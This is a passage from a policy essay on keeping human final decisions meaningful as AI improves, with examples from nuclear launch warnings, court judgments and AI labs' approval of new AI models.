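Requiring a human to make the final decision still prevents a software fault from launching a missile the way Knight Capital's software sent its orders, and it leaves a person accountable for the result. Whether it makes a wrong decision less likely depends on what that person knows, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

Better AI could even make the decision more dangerous. Suppose a nuclear warning system gives a false alarm once in ten years, and a president who knows this would launch in response to one false alarm in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10,000 a year. Now suppose AI reduces false alarms to one in 1,000 years. Because the system is almost never wrong, presidents trust it more and would launch in response to one false alarm in five. The chance of a mistaken launch doubles to 1 in 5,000 a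 year. These numbers are invented, and trust might not rise that much, but a ban on AI launch decisions wouldn't change either figure, because a president makes the decision in both cases.

A useful rule would therefore also cover the information that reaches the president. To confirm an attack, American officers look to both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radar that tracks the missiles. If one AI system combined the two into a single assessment, its mistake could defeat both checks. Congress could require that the satellite and radar readings reach the president's advisers by separate routes, even if AI also produces a summary.

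A judge who reads a well-written AI draft before forming a view may end up editing the system's decision instead of reaching their own. The EU AI Act classes systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, so its duties apply even when a judge signs the judgment. In serious cases, courts could go further and have judges write down a provisional view before reading the draft.

The same difficulty applies to Amodei's own limit on building new AI systems. He wrote in November that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times notes that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. People can still approve each new model, but their approval will mean less if AI has also written the tests and summarised the results.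 Mowshowitz describes a proposal from Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, for companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports wouldn't stop companies from handing the work over to AI, but they could show when the final human decision was becoming a formality.
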